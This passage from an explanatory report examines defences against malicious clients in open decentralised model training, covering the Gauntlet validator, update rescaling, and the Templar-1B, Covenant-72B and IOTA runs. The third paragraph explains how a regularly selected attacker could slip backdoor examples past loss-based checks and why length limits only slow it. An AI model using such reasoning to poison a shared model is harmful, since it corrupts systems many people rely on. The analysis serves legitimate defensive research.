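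A client could also copy someone else's update, or register several times and submit the same update each time. The validator therefore assigns each client its own data and checks whether the client's update lowers the loss more on those data than on other data. It also runs faster checks for late or badly formatted updates and for clients whose model has drifted from the shared one. Each failure multiplies part of the client's score by 0.75, so five failures reduce that part to about 24% of its previous value.

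These checks would be impossible on phones with secure aggregation. Here the training data are public, so the validator can assign them and test every update against examples of its own. The assigned data are also close to IID, so Lidin and colleagues expect honest updates to have similar lengths. In Templar-1B, the clients rescaled every update to the same length before averaging, and Covenant-72B scaled updates relative to their median length. This prevents one very long update from ruining the model before the validator can lower its sender's score.

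The 2025 paper says Gauntlet may fail to detect some malicious behaviour. A backdoor is an obvious candidate, because the loss score may not reveal it if no sampled example has the trigger. The attacker can train on its assigned data as required and add backdoor examples. The attacker would also take part far more often than a phone does. With about 17 contributors per round, a client that the validator regularly selects supplies about 6% of the average each time. Limits on the length of updates might only slow such an attack, as with norm clipping.

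Open registration also leaves no natural value for f. The validator's selection limits how many updates count, but not how many of them can come from one owner. Gauntlet pays disproportionately more for high scores, so someone with ten processors earns more by combining them in one client than by registering ten separate clients. This discourages people who want money from registering fake identities, but not an attacker willing to give up some of the reward.

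The validators themselves must be honest. Several of them stake tokens and combine their payment scores, but in the Templar-1B run the one with the largest stake chose the list of top clients and provided the saved models for newcomers. The run therefore had to assume that this validator was honest, instead of assuming an honest server.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a more cooperative design, also open to anyone, in which each machine holds only part of the model. The machines pass on intermediate results, called activations, as well as training signals. A false activation can corrupt what the next machine computes, so a robust average of the updates would not contain every fault. IOTA's validators continually measure each participant's contribution and pay accordingly.

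### Attacks in tests and attacks in the field

The accuracy losses cited in the dispute over phones come from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that data from real federated systems are proprietary, so outside researchers have to use public substitutes. Incident reports would not fully measure the danger either, because attacks can go unnoticed.

Open training runs leave more evidence because clients publish their updates, but the published tests cover only simple faults. In a simulation for the 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues compared a normal client with one that trained on twice as much data and one that fell three rounds behind. The three clients' ratings soon diverged. Neither of the unusual clients was trying to damage the model or introduce a backdoor. Lidin and colleagues also report that rescaling updates greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine clients in practice, but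 they give no figures and don't describe what those clients did.

During the Covenant-72B run, an average of 24.4 clients submitted updates in each round, and the system used an average of 16.9 of them. Lidin and colleagues give failed checks, poor quality and suspected copying as reasons for exclusion. The system also deliberately kept more clients active than it needed and never used more than 20 in a round, so the difference between the two averages is not an attack rate.
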